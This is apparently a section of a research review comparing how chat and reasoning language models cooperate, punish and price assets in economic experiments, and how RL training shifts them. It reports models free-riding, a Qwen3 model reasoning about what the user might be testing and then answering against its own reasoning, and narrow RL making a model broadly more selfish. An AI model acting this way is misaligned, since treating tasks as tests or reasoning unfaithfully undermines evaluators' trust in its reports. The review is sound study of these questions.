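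Models gave less with reasoning than without it in all 12 comparisons, but the size of the difference varied greatly. Cooperation fell sharply in the OpenAI and Google pairs and hardly changed in Claude. DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated even without reasoning, but here it had to contribute everything or nothing. In Wang and colleagues' public goods game, which allowed partial contributions, it had contributed exactly half of its endowment every time.

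Models that give less can be closer to human averages. In the dictator game, the reasoning models' average gifts ranged from 27.6% to 42.0%, almost the same as the range between Engel's average of 28% and the 43% in the six-country samples. Three of the four models without reasoning gave more than both human averages. However, R1's gifts had a standard deviation of only 4 percentage points, so it nearly always gave a little over a quarter, whereas people's gifts cluster at nothing and at half.

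In one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, humans cooperate about 37% of the time, according to the meta-analysis that Affonso cites. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash are nearly 60 percentage points above that, while their reasoning counterparts, o1 and Flash Thinking, are 21 and 34 points below it.

### Giving less and punishing less

Three more games measured whether a model would pay to punish somebody. In the ultimatum game, the model named the lowest offer it would accept, and it lost the money from any offer it refused. In second-party punishment, the prompt told the model that it had given a partner 50 points and received nothing, and the model could then pay 6 points to take 30 from the partner. Third-party punishment had the same price, but the player facing punishment had taken points from somebody else.

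Low giving and low punishment would suggest pure self-interest only if they occurred together. A player who wants only points would neither give nor punish, but low punishment alone could also come from an agreeable player who gives generously.

| Pair (without / with reasoning) | Lowest acceptable offer, out of 100 | Punished own partner | Punished on another's behalf |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 10.0 / 6.8 | 13% / 4% | 98% / 59% |
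| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 9.2 / 7.6 | 100% / 74% | 100% / 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 10.0 / 21.9 | 90% / 79% | 95% / 100% |

OpenAI's and Google's reasoning models punish less in all three games, though the difference between GPT-4o and o1 in the ultimatum game could be due to chance. DeepSeek's R1 punishes its own partner less than V3 does, but it refuses more offers and punishes on another player's behalf every time. With extended thinking, Claude's choices shift in the same directions as R1's.

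R1 never contributed to the public good, yet in each of 100 trials it paid 6 points to punish someone who had harmed a stranger. This is hard to reconcile with a general preference for points. o1's behavior fits such a preference better, but it still gave away 42% in the dictator game and paid for third-party punishment more than half the time.

### Mixed groups of GPT-4o and o1

To track this difference over time, Li and Shirado formed groups of four with zero to four o1 players and the rest GPT-4o. Each group played ten rounds of the public goods game without knowing how many rounds there would be. Groups of only GPT-4o kept contributing almost everything, while groups of only o1 contributed about 20% of the time throughout. In human groups, by contrast, contributions usually start fairly high and then decline.

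In groups with two GPT-4o and two o1 players, 57.5% of players contributed in the first round, but the rate later settled below 50%. GPT-4o contributed less over time and o1 contributed more, so o1 didn't always defect. Within mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by keeping its points while others contributed, but groups with more o1 players earned less in total.

Li and Shirado report average earnings of 3,932 points for all-GPT-4o groups and 740 for all-o1 groups. These figures appear to exclude the 4,000 points that each group's players received as endowments. Each contribution adds 100 points to the group's total, so 40 contributions (four players over ten rounds) can add at most 4,000. With the endowments included, the groups would have finished with about 7,900 and 4,700 points, a ratio of 1.7 to 1 instead of more than 5 to 1.

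### A public goods game with optional punishment

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapts an experiment that Özgür Gürerk and colleagues ran with people. Seven copies of one model play 15 rounds. At the start of each round, every player joins either a group that allows punishments and rewards or one that does not. Each player then contributes 0 to 20 tokens, and the experimenter multiplies each group's pool by 1.6 and splits it among its members.

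Each player also has a separate 20 tokens in each round. In the group with sanctions, a player can spend one token to give another player one or to take away three. If all seven players contribute everything and nobody punishes, each earns 52 tokens per round. If nobody contributes, each earns 40. In the table, free-riding means contributing 5 tokens or fewer.

| Players | Average contribution | Joined the group with sanctions | Free-riding | Punishments per reward | Tokens earned per round |
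|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | near 0% (final rounds) | 1.66 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
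| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

All five reasoning settings contributed less on average than the four chat models. The contributions followed four patterns over the rounds:

- The chat models moved toward high contributions, as people did. People had at first preferred the group without sanctions, then gradually moved to the other one.
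- o1-mini's contributions fell to zero as its players left the group with sanctions.
- o3-mini at low and medium effort kept contributing about the same amount, around 10 tokens, whatever happened.
- o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort swung between high and low contributions.

Only o1-mini clearly became a free-rider, although the paper's subtitle describes reasoning models in general that way. o1-preview contributed 5 tokens or fewer about half the time, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues could afford only one run of it. o3-mini at medium effort never free-rode and always joined the group with sanctions.

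The earnings show how much the players punished one another. Each contributed token adds 0.6 tokens to the total, a reward only moves a token from one player to another, and a punishment destroys four. Without punishment, players would therefore earn, on average, 40 tokens plus 0.6 times the average contribution. This formula gives 48.2 for GPT-4o, almost exactly what it earned. It gives 47.5 for o3-mini at high effort, which earned only 37.0, so punishment must have lowered its players' earnings by more than 10 tokens each per round.

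At high effort, o3-mini punished readily. People used more punishments than rewards, whereas the chat models relied mostly on rewards. At medium and high effort, o3-mini was closer to people in this respect than any of the chat models were, even though it contributed less than they did.

### How o1-mini came to free-ride

Every player had to give a reason for each decision, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues followed one o1-mini player through the game. In the first round, it joined the group with sanctions and contributed 10 tokens, writing that this "balances personal gain with supporting the group project". Other copies of o1-mini then punished it so heavily that its payoff was about −10.7 tokens.

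In the second round, the model moved to the group without sanctions and contributed nothing. It wrote that others had been contributing around 10 tokens and called free-riding the "optimal strategy to maximize personal gain". It later wrote that this had worked without any penalties. By round ten, the others in its group were also contributing little or nothing, and the model still kept all its tokens.

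Calculation only partly explains this behavior. The player began by sharing half and changed its strategy after copies of itself punished it. If its partners had tolerated a contribution of 10 tokens, it might have stayed and kept contributing.

Llama also justified contributing everything by self-interest, writing that it would maximize the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". This reasoning is wrong on its own, because in a group of seven a contributor gets back only about 0.23 tokens for each token contributed. However, Llama added that contributing could influence the rewards it received. Judging from its earnings and its ratio of punishments to rewards, Llama's players each gave out roughly 18 reward tokens per round. Contributing all 20 tokens costs a player about 15, so if the rewards went mainly to contributors, players earned more by contributing.

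Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the reasons the models gave for their choices. For both the increasingly cooperative models and o1-mini, the reasons for choosing a group included maximizing payoff in about 94% of cases. The reasons for choosing a contribution favored cooperation in 92% of cases for the cooperative models and 28% for o1-mini, whose reasons also openly favored free-riding in 28% of cases. As with the offers in the ultimatum game, the stated reasons may not explain the choices.

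### Reasoning prompts, modes and training

In these experiments, "reasoning" refers to three different changes. A chain-of-thought prompt changes what a model writes before answering, and a reasoning mode lets the user switch a longer chain of thought on or off. Only the third, reasoning training, changes the model's weights. Comparing checkpoints from before and after reasoning RL isolates the effect of the training only if both checkpoints write the same amount.

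The chain-of-thought prompt cut GPT-4o's contributions from 96% to 33% without further training, so a large drop doesn't require reasoning RL. But writing out reasons doesn't always lower contributions. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, the chat models also had to state their reasons, and every model was instructed to reason deeply when choosing a group. GPT-4o still contributed 13.7 tokens on average and never free-rode.

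GPT-4o and o1 differ in both training and how much they reason before answering. On average, GPT-4o took about 2 seconds to respond and o1 about 26. Li and Shirado assume that the models in each pair share training data and algorithms because they were released close together, but companies can change a lot between releases. V3 and R1 are a better pair because DeepSeek built both from the same base model. However, R1 also had its own SFT and further preference training, and V3 cooperated so rarely in the prisoner's dilemma that a large drop was impossible.

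Only the Claude 3.7 Sonnet pair compares the same model with reasoning on and off. Extended thinking lowered its cooperation by 4 points in the prisoner's dilemma and 6 in the public goods game, whereas the OpenAI and Google pairs differ by 76 to 98 points. With o3-mini, average contributions instead rose from 9.3 to 11.1 and then 12.6 tokens as reasoning effort increased. The last figure comes from a single run in which almost 30% of the contributions were free-riding, so it is weak evidence that more effort raises contributions. Still, longer reasoning doesn't reduce contributions in every model.

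Comparing a model with its reasoning mode on and off can't isolate the effect of reasoning RL, because the model has had the same training in both modes. If that training had made Claude less cooperative overall, switching extended thinking off wouldn't undo it. But Claude cooperated in at least 99% of trials with thinking off, so its training can't have made it much less cooperative overall in these two games.

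Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without a thinking stage, on individual choices about money. The models chose between a sure amount and a gamble, such as $20 for certain or a 40% chance of $55, which is worth $22 on average. The prompt didn't give them a goal. With thinking on, Qwen3 4B switched sharply from the sure amount to the gamble at about the point where the gamble became worth more on average. When models answered without thinking, their choices often barely changed with the difference in average value.

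Thinking therefore led the model to maximize expected money without being told to. This isn't greed, because nobody else loses when it picks the better gamble. In a one-shot public goods game, the same habit would lead it to keep its points. But choices that barely change with a gamble's value suggest that a model isn't working through the problem, so thinking may improve the model's understanding of the task more than it changes its preferences.

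Qwen3 didn't maximize money in every task. With thinking on, the 4B model asked $5.17 on average to sell everyday items such as mugs and notebooks, but would pay up to $7.89 to buy them. People usually ask for more as sellers than they would pay as buyers, and a trader trying to maximize money would have little reason to do the opposite. Tak and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness may have taught the models to name fair prices. They also ran the dictator game, but analyzed how induced emotions such as sadness change giving, so it isn't clear whether thinking alone makes Qwen3 give less.

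They also compared the Think and Instruct versions of OLMo 3 7B, which are separately trained models. The direct evidence on the effects of training still comes from open lineages such as DeepSeekMath, where cooperation collapsed after mathematical RL, and Nemotron-Cascade, where it did not.

### Newer reasoning models that cooperate

A more recent study, *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), found no general decline in cooperation from older models to newer reasoning models. Each model played 20-round prisoner's dilemmas against scripted partners. In each round, both players earned 5 points if they both cooperated and 3 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 7 and the cooperator 2. The older models' average cooperation rates ranged from 42.9% for GPT-4o to 56.8% for Claude 3.5. Among the newer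 reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated 56.7% of the time, GPT-5.2 54.4% and Gemini 3 52.3%.

Cooperation depended strongly on the partner, which these averages don't show. Half of the scripted partners were generous, rewarding cooperation and often forgiving defection. The rest followed an extortion strategy, cooperating just enough to tempt the other player into cooperating. The newer models cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with extortionists.

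de Melo and colleagues based their design on an earlier experiment with people, who responded in the same direction but much less consistently. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how much of the variation a factor explains, the partner's strategy scores 0.18 for people and between 0.69 and 0.95 for the three newer models.

Cooperating with a generous partner is also in a player's own interest over 20 rounds, so the 91% doesn't show that these models are generous. The results with extortionists are more informative. In theory, an extortion strategy works because the other player still earns the most over a long game by cooperating. A player who had figured this out and cared only about points would give in. The newer models mostly refused, and Claude wrote in one game that it wanted to signal that it wouldn't tolerate exploitation. Refusing may have lost them points, much as punishment does, though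 a model that hadn't worked out its partner's strategy might also defect to protect itself.

The models differ even more in last rounds. With generous partners, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated with partners who had a good reputation, and less reliably with those who had a bad one.

De Melo and colleagues also used a harmony game, in which cooperating earns a player more whatever the partner does. The older models cooperated in only about 60% of rounds, often trying to match a partner's bad choice, while the newer ones always cooperated. Some of the older models' failures to cooperate in other games may therefore come from misunderstanding the payoffs.

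This comparison has the same weakness as the earlier pairs. De Melo and colleagues point out that the newer models differ from the older ones in size, data and preference training. The newer models also had to explain every decision, which the older ones didn't have to do in the main runs. When de Melo and colleagues reduced the newer models' thinking budgets, those models still did better in the harmony game than the older ones, so the improvement doesn't come only from thinking longer when choosing. Not all newer models cooperate, since GPT-5 Nano almost never did in Affonso's study.

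### Greed or the answer to an exercise

A prompt with points, a multiplier and two lettered options looks like a game theory homework problem, and the textbook answer for a single round is to keep the points. A model that has learned to search for correct answers could choose this one without having a selfish preference. Li and Shirado suggest that the behavior could instead come from a zero-sum outlook inherited from the poker programs that inspired some reasoning techniques. That seems less likely because RL on math problems involves no opponent. Their experiments don't test the idea.

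Tak and colleagues print a chain of thought in which a model treats a choice as a test. Asked whether it preferred $20 or $30, Qwen3 8B noted that an AI has no preferences and can't receive money. It then considered whether "the expected answer" was $30 because that is more money, and it spent most of its reasoning on what the user might be testing. It decided to respond "Indifferent", but it answered $30. This is a single example, and the answer doesn't follow from the reasoning, but a model that wanted money probably wouldn't reason this way.

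The wording of the game also matters. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues described it as a community project in which members invest, without changing the payoffs, o1-mini's free-riding fell from 69% to 46% of choices. This is consistent with the model responding differently to exercises than to stories, but people respond to framing too, and the 46% comes from a single run.

Other results suggest that the models don't simply maximize their own payoff. The payoff-maximizing gift in the dictator game is zero, which takes no reasoning to find, yet the four reasoning models gave between 28% and 42%. R1 paid for punishments that could earn it nothing. o1-mini contributed 5.4 tokens on average at the usual multiplier of 1.6, but only 1.4 tokens in a run with a multiplier of 2.5. Contributing nothing would maximize its payoff in a single round at either multiplier, and people contribute more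 when the return is higher.

Free-riding isn't clearly the best choice in the repeated game either. In Li and Shirado's groups, a player earns 200 points per round if everybody contributes, 250 in a round where they alone keep their points, and 100 when nobody contributes. If the other players stop contributing for good after a defection, contributing earns at least as much on average as free-riding whenever the chance of another round is at least one third. The players didn't know this chance, but after several rounds they could reasonably have expected more. By keeping their points, groups of o1 gave up most of what they could have gained.

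Free-riding is acquisitive under both explanations, since the model keeps points it could have shared, but the remedy would differ. If o1 maximizes its own payoff only because the prompt gave it no goal, asking it to maximize the group's total should make it contribute. Li and Shirado cite earlier work in which models suggested cooperative options once the prompt specified such preferences, but they didn't try this with o1.

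Newer models don't all assume the same goal when none is given. GPT-5.2 tended to cooperate with a generous partner and then defect in the last round, which is close to what a careful payoff-maximizer would do. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept cooperating in the last round, even though defecting would have earned it 7 points instead of 5 whenever its partner cooperated.

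## Asset markets: pricing near value and bubbles when models reason

People in laboratory asset markets often bid prices up to several times what an asset is worth, and reasoning can make a model behave more like them. In one study, six chat models mostly traded close to the asset's value. In another, several models produced price bubbles as large as people's, and Qwen3-14B did so only with its reasoning mode on. In one-shot public goods games, by contrast, reasoning models from OpenAI and Google contributed far less than people do.

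### What a share is worth

In a typical experiment, each trader starts with cash and shares and can trade with the others for a fixed number of periods. Everyone knows what dividends a share may pay, so anyone can calculate its fundamental value, the price at which holding the share earns as much on average as holding cash.

Smith, Lohrenz and colleagues (2014), in *Irrational exuberance and neural crash warning signals during endogenous experimental market bubbles*, used a share that paid either 0.40 or 1.00 units of cash each period, with equal probability, so it paid 0.70 on average. Cash earned 5% interest. A buyer who pays a price P therefore gives up 0.05 × P in interest per period to collect an average dividend of 0.70. If the price stays the same, these amounts are equal when

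P = 0.70 / 0.05 = 14.

The experimenters also bought back every share for 14 at the end, which kept the value at 14 throughout.

Suppose the price is 28. The cash needed to buy one share would earn 1.40 in interest, twice the average dividend. A buyer must therefore resell the share for 28.70 in the next period to break even, and for more than that to make a profit. A buyer in the last period gets back 14.70 on average.

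People often take that chance. Smith, Lohrenz and colleagues ran 16 markets with about 20 traders each. The median peak price was 64.30, more than four times the value, with a range of 19.68 to 156.01. Every bubble ended in a crash, and the median price in the final period was 14.13. Smith, Suchanek and Williams (1988) used an earlier 15-period design in *Bubbles, Crashes, and Endogenous Expectations in Experimental Spot Asset Markets* and found bubbles in 14 of 22 markets. Experienced traders produced fewer of them, so the human baseline depends on practice, as it does in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

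### Chat models trading near value

*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) adapted this market for six commercial chat models. Twenty copies of one model, each with 100 units of cash and four shares, traded for 30 periods after three practice periods. In each period, every copy forecast future prices and submitted orders to buy or sell. A program then set the single price at which the most shares would change hands. Each copy could write down plans and insights for later use. For comparison, Henning and colleagues ran 19 markets with 342 people.

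The table gives the typical distance between the price and 14, measured as the square root of the study's mean squared deviation. The last column shows which of three descriptions the researchers considered closest.

| Traders | Typical distance from value | Correlation with people's average price path | Closest description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | 0.00 | Rational |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 0.05 | Rational |
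| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.8 | −0.40 | Erratic |
| Mistral Large | 2.4 | −0.11 | Human |
| Grok-2 | 4.2 | 0.56 | Human |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 | 0.49 | Human |
| People | 20.7 | – | – |

Henning and colleagues conclude that language models are generally "textbook-rational" traders. This describes Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o well. The three models labeled "human" produce price paths shaped like people's, but their bubbles are much smaller. Grok-2's price rose and then fell but never exceeded 22, while the price in the human markets averaged 31 and reached 102.

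Gemini 1.5 Pro made the opposite mistake. Its copies sold shares for as little as 7, a price at which a trader who understood the dividends would have bought them. GPT-3.5's price rose without crashing, but the size of the rise is uncertain. The study reports a typical distance from fundamental value of 5.1, but its summary of GPT-3.5's prices (average 16.48, standard deviation 0.92) implies about 2.6. Both figures are far below the human one.

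The instructions made the right price easy to guess. They stated several times that each share would turn into 14 units of cash at the end, and warned against paying more than 14 near the last period. A model that anchored on 14 would trade at the right price without dividing 0.70 by 0.05. People saw the number on their screens throughout and still produced bubbles, so anchoring can't explain the whole difference between people and models. But people had only 20 seconds to place their orders, while the models had no time limit.

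### Whether the models' strategies vary less

Henning and colleagues also conclude that the models' strategies vary less than people's. They measure this variation by the variance of the traders' final portfolio values, which ranges from 22.8 for GPT-4o to 50.0 for Mistral Large, but they give no matching figure for people.

The measure is also a poor guide to strategy when the price stays near value, because very different strategies could produce similar final portfolios. At a price of 14, shares and cash earn the same on average, so it hardly matters which a trader holds. The starting portfolio is worth 156 units (100 in cash and four shares at 14), and after 30 periods at 5% it grows to about 674 on average, whether the trader never trades or buys and sells at 14 in every period.

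In the mixed markets, four copies of each of the six models traded together. Average final portfolios ranged from 669 for Grok-2 to 690 for Mistral Large, so no model earned much more than it would have by doing nothing. Prices stayed near value in two of the three mixed markets, while the third formed a bubble that peaked lower than those in human markets. Three runs are too few to estimate how often bubbles form, but they show that a group of mostly sensible traders can still push the price well above value.

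### A market where forecasts set the price

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, used a different market, which comes from an experiment with people by Hommes, Sonnemans and colleagues (2008), *Expectations and bubbles in asset pricing experiments*. Nobody trades in this one. Six participants act as advisers to pension funds and forecast the price of a share for 50 periods. Funds whose advisers expect a high price buy more shares, so the experimenters calculate the current price from the forecasts:

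price now = (average forecast for the next period + 3) / 1.05,

where 3 is the average dividend and 1.05 reflects the 5% interest rate. The fundamental value is 3 / 0.05 = 60. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is exactly 60. If everyone forecasts 200, it is about 193. High forecasts therefore largely come true, and the pull back toward 60 is weak. Participants know the average dividend and the interest rate but not the formula. Forecasts can't exceed 1,000, which participants find out only if they try.

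Each participant earns up to 1,300 points per period for an accurate forecast and nothing if the forecast is off by 7 or more. An error of 7 is almost 12% of a price of 60 but less than 1% of a price of 800. Six participants who always forecast 60 would all earn the maximum, while nearly everyone earns fewer points in a steep bubble.

These rules make bubbles harder to stop than in Henning and colleagues' market. There, a trader who thinks 28 is too much for a share can profit by selling at that price, which also pushes the price down. In the forecasting market, someone who thinks the price is too high can only submit a lower forecast, and loses points if the other five don't follow. The instructions also don't state the fundamental value or promise to buy the shares back at that price.

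Bubbles formed in five of the six human markets. Hommes and colleagues attribute them to trend chasing, in which participants expect a rising price to keep rising and so push it up further.

### Fifteen models in the forecasting market

Saxena and colleagues ran this market with six copies of each of 15 models. They counted a bubble whenever the price stayed above 300, five times the asset's value, for at least three periods. The table shows nine of the models.

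| Participants | Average price | Average peak price | Runs with a bubble |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 430 | 913 | 100% |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 425 | 954 | 100% |
| Qwen3-14B | 255 | 919 | 100% |
| People | 204 | 790 | 83% |
| Qwen3-32B | 187 | 428 | 40% |
| o3 | 145 | 810 | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 76 | 95 | 0% |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 68 | 77 | 0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 61 | 61 | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60 | 60 | 0% |

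Forecasts were limited to 1,000, which caps the price at about 955, and OLMo 3 7B Think reached that cap in almost every run. At the other extreme, Gemini 3 Flash always forecast exactly 60, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini stayed at or very near 60.

The remaining seven models formed no bubbles, but most of their copies made systematically biased forecasts. A stable price therefore doesn't mean that a model has correctly estimated what the share is worth. Copies of the same model also made different forecasts of the same price, except for copies of Gemini 3 Flash. These forecasts are more direct evidence of how much copies vary than the similar portfolios in the trading market.

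A bubble can be rational in this market. If everyone expects the gap between the price and 60 to grow by 5% per period, the formula makes that forecast come true. Saxena and colleagues call a bubble speculative if it grows significantly faster than 5% per period. By this test, 80% of people's bubbles were speculative. Among the five models that formed bubbles, the share was 17% for o3 and between 71% and 100% for the other four.

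According to Saxena and colleagues, Qwen3-14B resembled people most closely, but its bubbles formed faster and deflated more slowly. They took about 7 periods to form, compared with 16 for people's, and prices took about 9 periods to fall by half after the peak, compared with 3.

### Qwen3-14B with reasoning switched off

All five models that formed bubbles are reasoning models. To test whether reasoning causes the bubbles, Saxena and colleagues ran Qwen3-14B with its reasoning mode on and off under otherwise identical conditions. Bubbles formed in all 20 runs with reasoning on and in none of the 40 runs with it off.

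Both conditions use the same weights, so the result shows the effect of writing a long chain of thought, not of reasoning RL. With reasoning off, the model still had to give a short justification before its forecast, but this evidently wasn't enough to start a bubble.

Switching reasoning off kept Qwen3-14B's pricing errors from growing into a bubble, but 90% of its copies still made biased forecasts. In another test, Saxena and colleagues left reasoning off but told the model to look for accelerating trends, for example by fitting quadratic or exponential curves. Bubbles formed in 52% of 40 runs, so curve fitting is probably part of how reasoning produces them. However, the prompt also told the model to take its time and think step by step, so it may have changed more than the choice of curve.

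The two OLMo 3 models fit this pattern, as the Think version always formed bubbles and the Instruct version never did. But the two were trained separately, so writing a longer chain of thought may not be the cause. Reasoning also doesn't always lead to bubbles. GPT-5 mini, the two Gemini Flash models and two small models distilled from DeepSeek's R1 all reason, and none formed bubbles.

### Middling capability and aggressive extrapolation

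Saxena and colleagues propose two conditions for a model to form bubbles. The model must be capable enough to extrapolate an accelerating trend, but not so capable that it calculates the fundamental value and forecasts that. It must also tend to make aggressive forecasts.

They measured capability as the average of three benchmark scores: Humanity's Last Exam (difficult academic questions), AIME 2025 (a mathematics competition) and SciCode (scientific programming). To measure aggressiveness, they showed every model the same table of past prices and asked it to forecast the price two periods later. The price in the table had risen from 53.65 to 67.47 over six periods, and the increases had grown from 1.53 to 3.98.

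A model that calculated the asset's value might forecast 60. Repeating the last increase twice gives about 75.4, while letting the increases keep growing at their average pace gives about 77.3. The small gap between the last two forecasts compounds because each forecast feeds into the price that everyone extrapolates from next.

In the experiments, low-scoring models with cautious forecasts formed no bubbles, and high-scoring models generally stayed near 60 even if they had extrapolated aggressively in the test. Bubbles came from mid-scoring models that extrapolated aggressively. Consistent with this, in runs with bubbles the models' justifications usually mentioned accelerating trends more often and the fundamental value less often. GPT-4.1 was an exception. It often extrapolated from accelerating trends but made its forecasts more cautious while the price was rising, and it never formed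 a bubble.

The account is plausible, but Saxena and colleagues developed it from the same 15 models it explains. It would be more convincing if it correctly predicted which new models form bubbles. Also, "middling" is relative to the models tested, so a model's position will change as models improve.

Familiarity with the experiment might explain some of the good performance credited to capability. When Saxena and colleagues showed the models the instructions, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash identified the original study, and Gemini 2.5 Flash described its main result. These are the three models that stayed near 60. But o3 and GPT-4.1 also recognized the study, and o3 formed a bubble every time, so recognition alone doesn't determine what a model does. Qwen3-14B showed no sign of recognizing the study, so it was probably not copying a remembered result.

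### Stable prices and profit-seeking

Saxena and colleagues argue that the bubbles they observed challenge the earlier conclusion that language models keep markets stable. But the two studies don't directly contradict each other, because they share no models and use different rules. Claude 3.5 Sonnet might produce a bubble in the forecasting market, and Qwen3-14B might trade steadily at 14 if the instructions stated that number.

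Reasoning does not always make models less like people. It moved Qwen3-14B toward human-like speculation, whereas o1 and other reasoning models shared less than people do in social dilemmas. Reasoning may make a model work harder at whatever the prompt appears to reward, which could explain both results, since that means keeping points in a public goods game and extending the trend in a forecasting task. Nobody appears to have tested this by switching one model's reasoning on and off in both tasks.

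Trading near value is also compatible with pure self-interest. Henning and colleagues told every copy that its top priority was to maximize its total earnings. A selfish trader surrounded by others who know the value has no reason to pay more than 14 or accept less, so a market of only selfish traders could still avoid a bubble.

When a bubble forms, a trader seeking profit may join it for a while. Caltech's *Neuroeconomists Confirm Warren Buffett's Wisdom*, a summary of the 2014 experiment, reports that the highest earners bought early and sold while the price was still rising. The lowest earners bought as the price went up and kept buying as it fell. Both groups took part in the bubble but only the first profited, so participation alone is a poor measure of how well a trader pursues money.

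Gemini 3 Flash's behavior depended on the other participants in the market. It always forecast 60 when the others were its own copies. When Saxena and colleagues put one copy in a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B, it started at 60 but soon began to predict the others' forecasts and follow the trend. It earned 536 points per period, compared with 388 for the Qwen copies, and bubbles formed and burst faster than in all-Qwen markets.

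GPT-5 mini also abandoned 60 in the same position, but more cautiously. It made bubbles form more slowly and earned 320 points per period, while its Qwen partners earned 406. Both models had the same incentive to forecast accurately, and the one that forecast more successfully made the market less stable.

Stable models don't always keep a mixed market stable. Saxena and colleagues combined six different models, only two of which form bubbles on their own. Bubbles appeared in about half of the 50 runs, sometimes after 25 fairly quiet periods.

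None of these results measures acquisitive behavior as the sharing games do. Participants in the forecasting market can't take points from one another, since each earns points only for the accuracy of their own forecasts. In the trading market, selling a share for 28 does take money from the buyer, but the buyer agreed to the price, and a trader can be generous only by deliberately making a bad trade. Mispricing reflects how well traders understand the asset and one another, and it can be large or small whether or not they are greedy.

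### The missing base checkpoints

Henning and colleagues used finished commercial chat models, and all 15 models in *Machine Spirits* had gone through post-training. No published experiment appears to have put a base model in this kind of market, so it is unknown whether the chat models traded near value because of post-training or whether their base models would have done the same.

OLMo 3 would suit this test well because its base model is public and its two post-trained versions behave so differently. The forecasting market also suits base models unusually well because they can continue a table of past prices without following instructions. If the base model chased trends as people do, the Instruct version's stable prices would probably come from post-training. If the base model kept prices stable, the Think version's bubbles would more likely come from its own post-training or its long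 chain of thought. Varying how much each checkpoint writes before its forecast would help separate those two causes.

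## Models trained directly on payoffs and deals

Researchers can train one model on a known reward and compare its behavior before and after, rather than comparing released checkpoints. They have done this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, haggling over consumer goods, and economics exercises. Training a model to exploit a cooperative partner in the prisoner's dilemma made it more selfish in other tasks. But in the haggling experiment, models bargained hardest after imitating another model, and rewarding them for their own share of the gains reversed most of that increase.

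### Payoffs in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans (2025) trained a model with reinforcement learning to maximize its own payoff in the repeated prisoner's dilemma against a cooperative opponent, and the model learned to defect.

Whether a model learns to defect depends on its partner. Suppose the game lasts ten rounds, mutual cooperation earns each player 1 per round, mutual defection earns 0, and defecting against a cooperator earns 1.5. If the partner always cooperates, always defecting earns 15 and always cooperating earns 10. If the partner starts by cooperating and then copies the model's last move, always defecting earns 1.5 and always cooperating earns 10. Since the model learned to defect, its partner probably retaliated too little for cooperating to earn more.

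Jiao and colleagues then gave the model three tests it had not been trained on. The first was the dictator game. The second was Social Value Orientation (SVO), a task that measures how much weight a person gives to other people's welfare relative to their own. For example, a participant might choose between 85 points for each player and 100 for themselves with 50 for the other. An individualist takes the 100 because the other player's loss doesn't matter to them. According to *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026), people with more prosocial scores also cooperate more in the centipede game, a social dilemma in which players take turns. The third was the Narcissistic Admiration and Rivalry Questionnaire, which asks people how well statements about their own greatness and about their rivals describe them.

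After RL, the model was consistently more selfish and individualistic than before. The abstract doesn't report the size of the shift, name the model, or mention any control runs. A drop in the average gift from 50% to either 45% or zero would fit its description. Many chat models start out giving more than people do, so it is also unclear whether this one ended up more selfish than people.

The dictator game and SVO resemble the training task, because the other player can't respond. A model that had learned to take points from a passive partner might keep doing so. The questionnaire is less like the training task, since it involves no payoffs, but it records which statements a model endorses, not how it treats others. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) cautions that a model trained by RL on social play doesn't necessarily acquire human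 mental states. A higher narcissism score needn't mean that the model has become narcissistic in the way a person can.

An obvious control would be to train a second copy of the model to cooperate with the same partner. If that copy also became more selfish, the cause would be RL on the game in general rather than the selfish reward. Shuffling the action labels during training would rule out the possibility that the model had only learned to prefer a particular label.

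Training on payoffs can produce cooperative agents as well as defectors. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that ordinary RL with several agents in a social dilemma makes cooperation fail. The researchers then adapted Advantage Alignment, an algorithm that accounts for how an agent's actions influence what its opponents learn, and trained agents against a varied pool of opponents. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, these agents learned tit-for-tat, which cooperates with cooperators but is hard to exploit.

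### Haggling with private price limits

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to haggle over products from Craigslist and Amazon listings. The buyer has a private maximum price b, and the seller has a private minimum price s. If they agree on a price p, the buyer gains b − p and the seller gains p − s, so they divide b − s between them. For example, if a buyer would pay up to $1,200 for a laptop and the seller would accept $900, a price of $1,050 splits the $300 gain equally. If b is below s, no price benefits both, and they should walk away.

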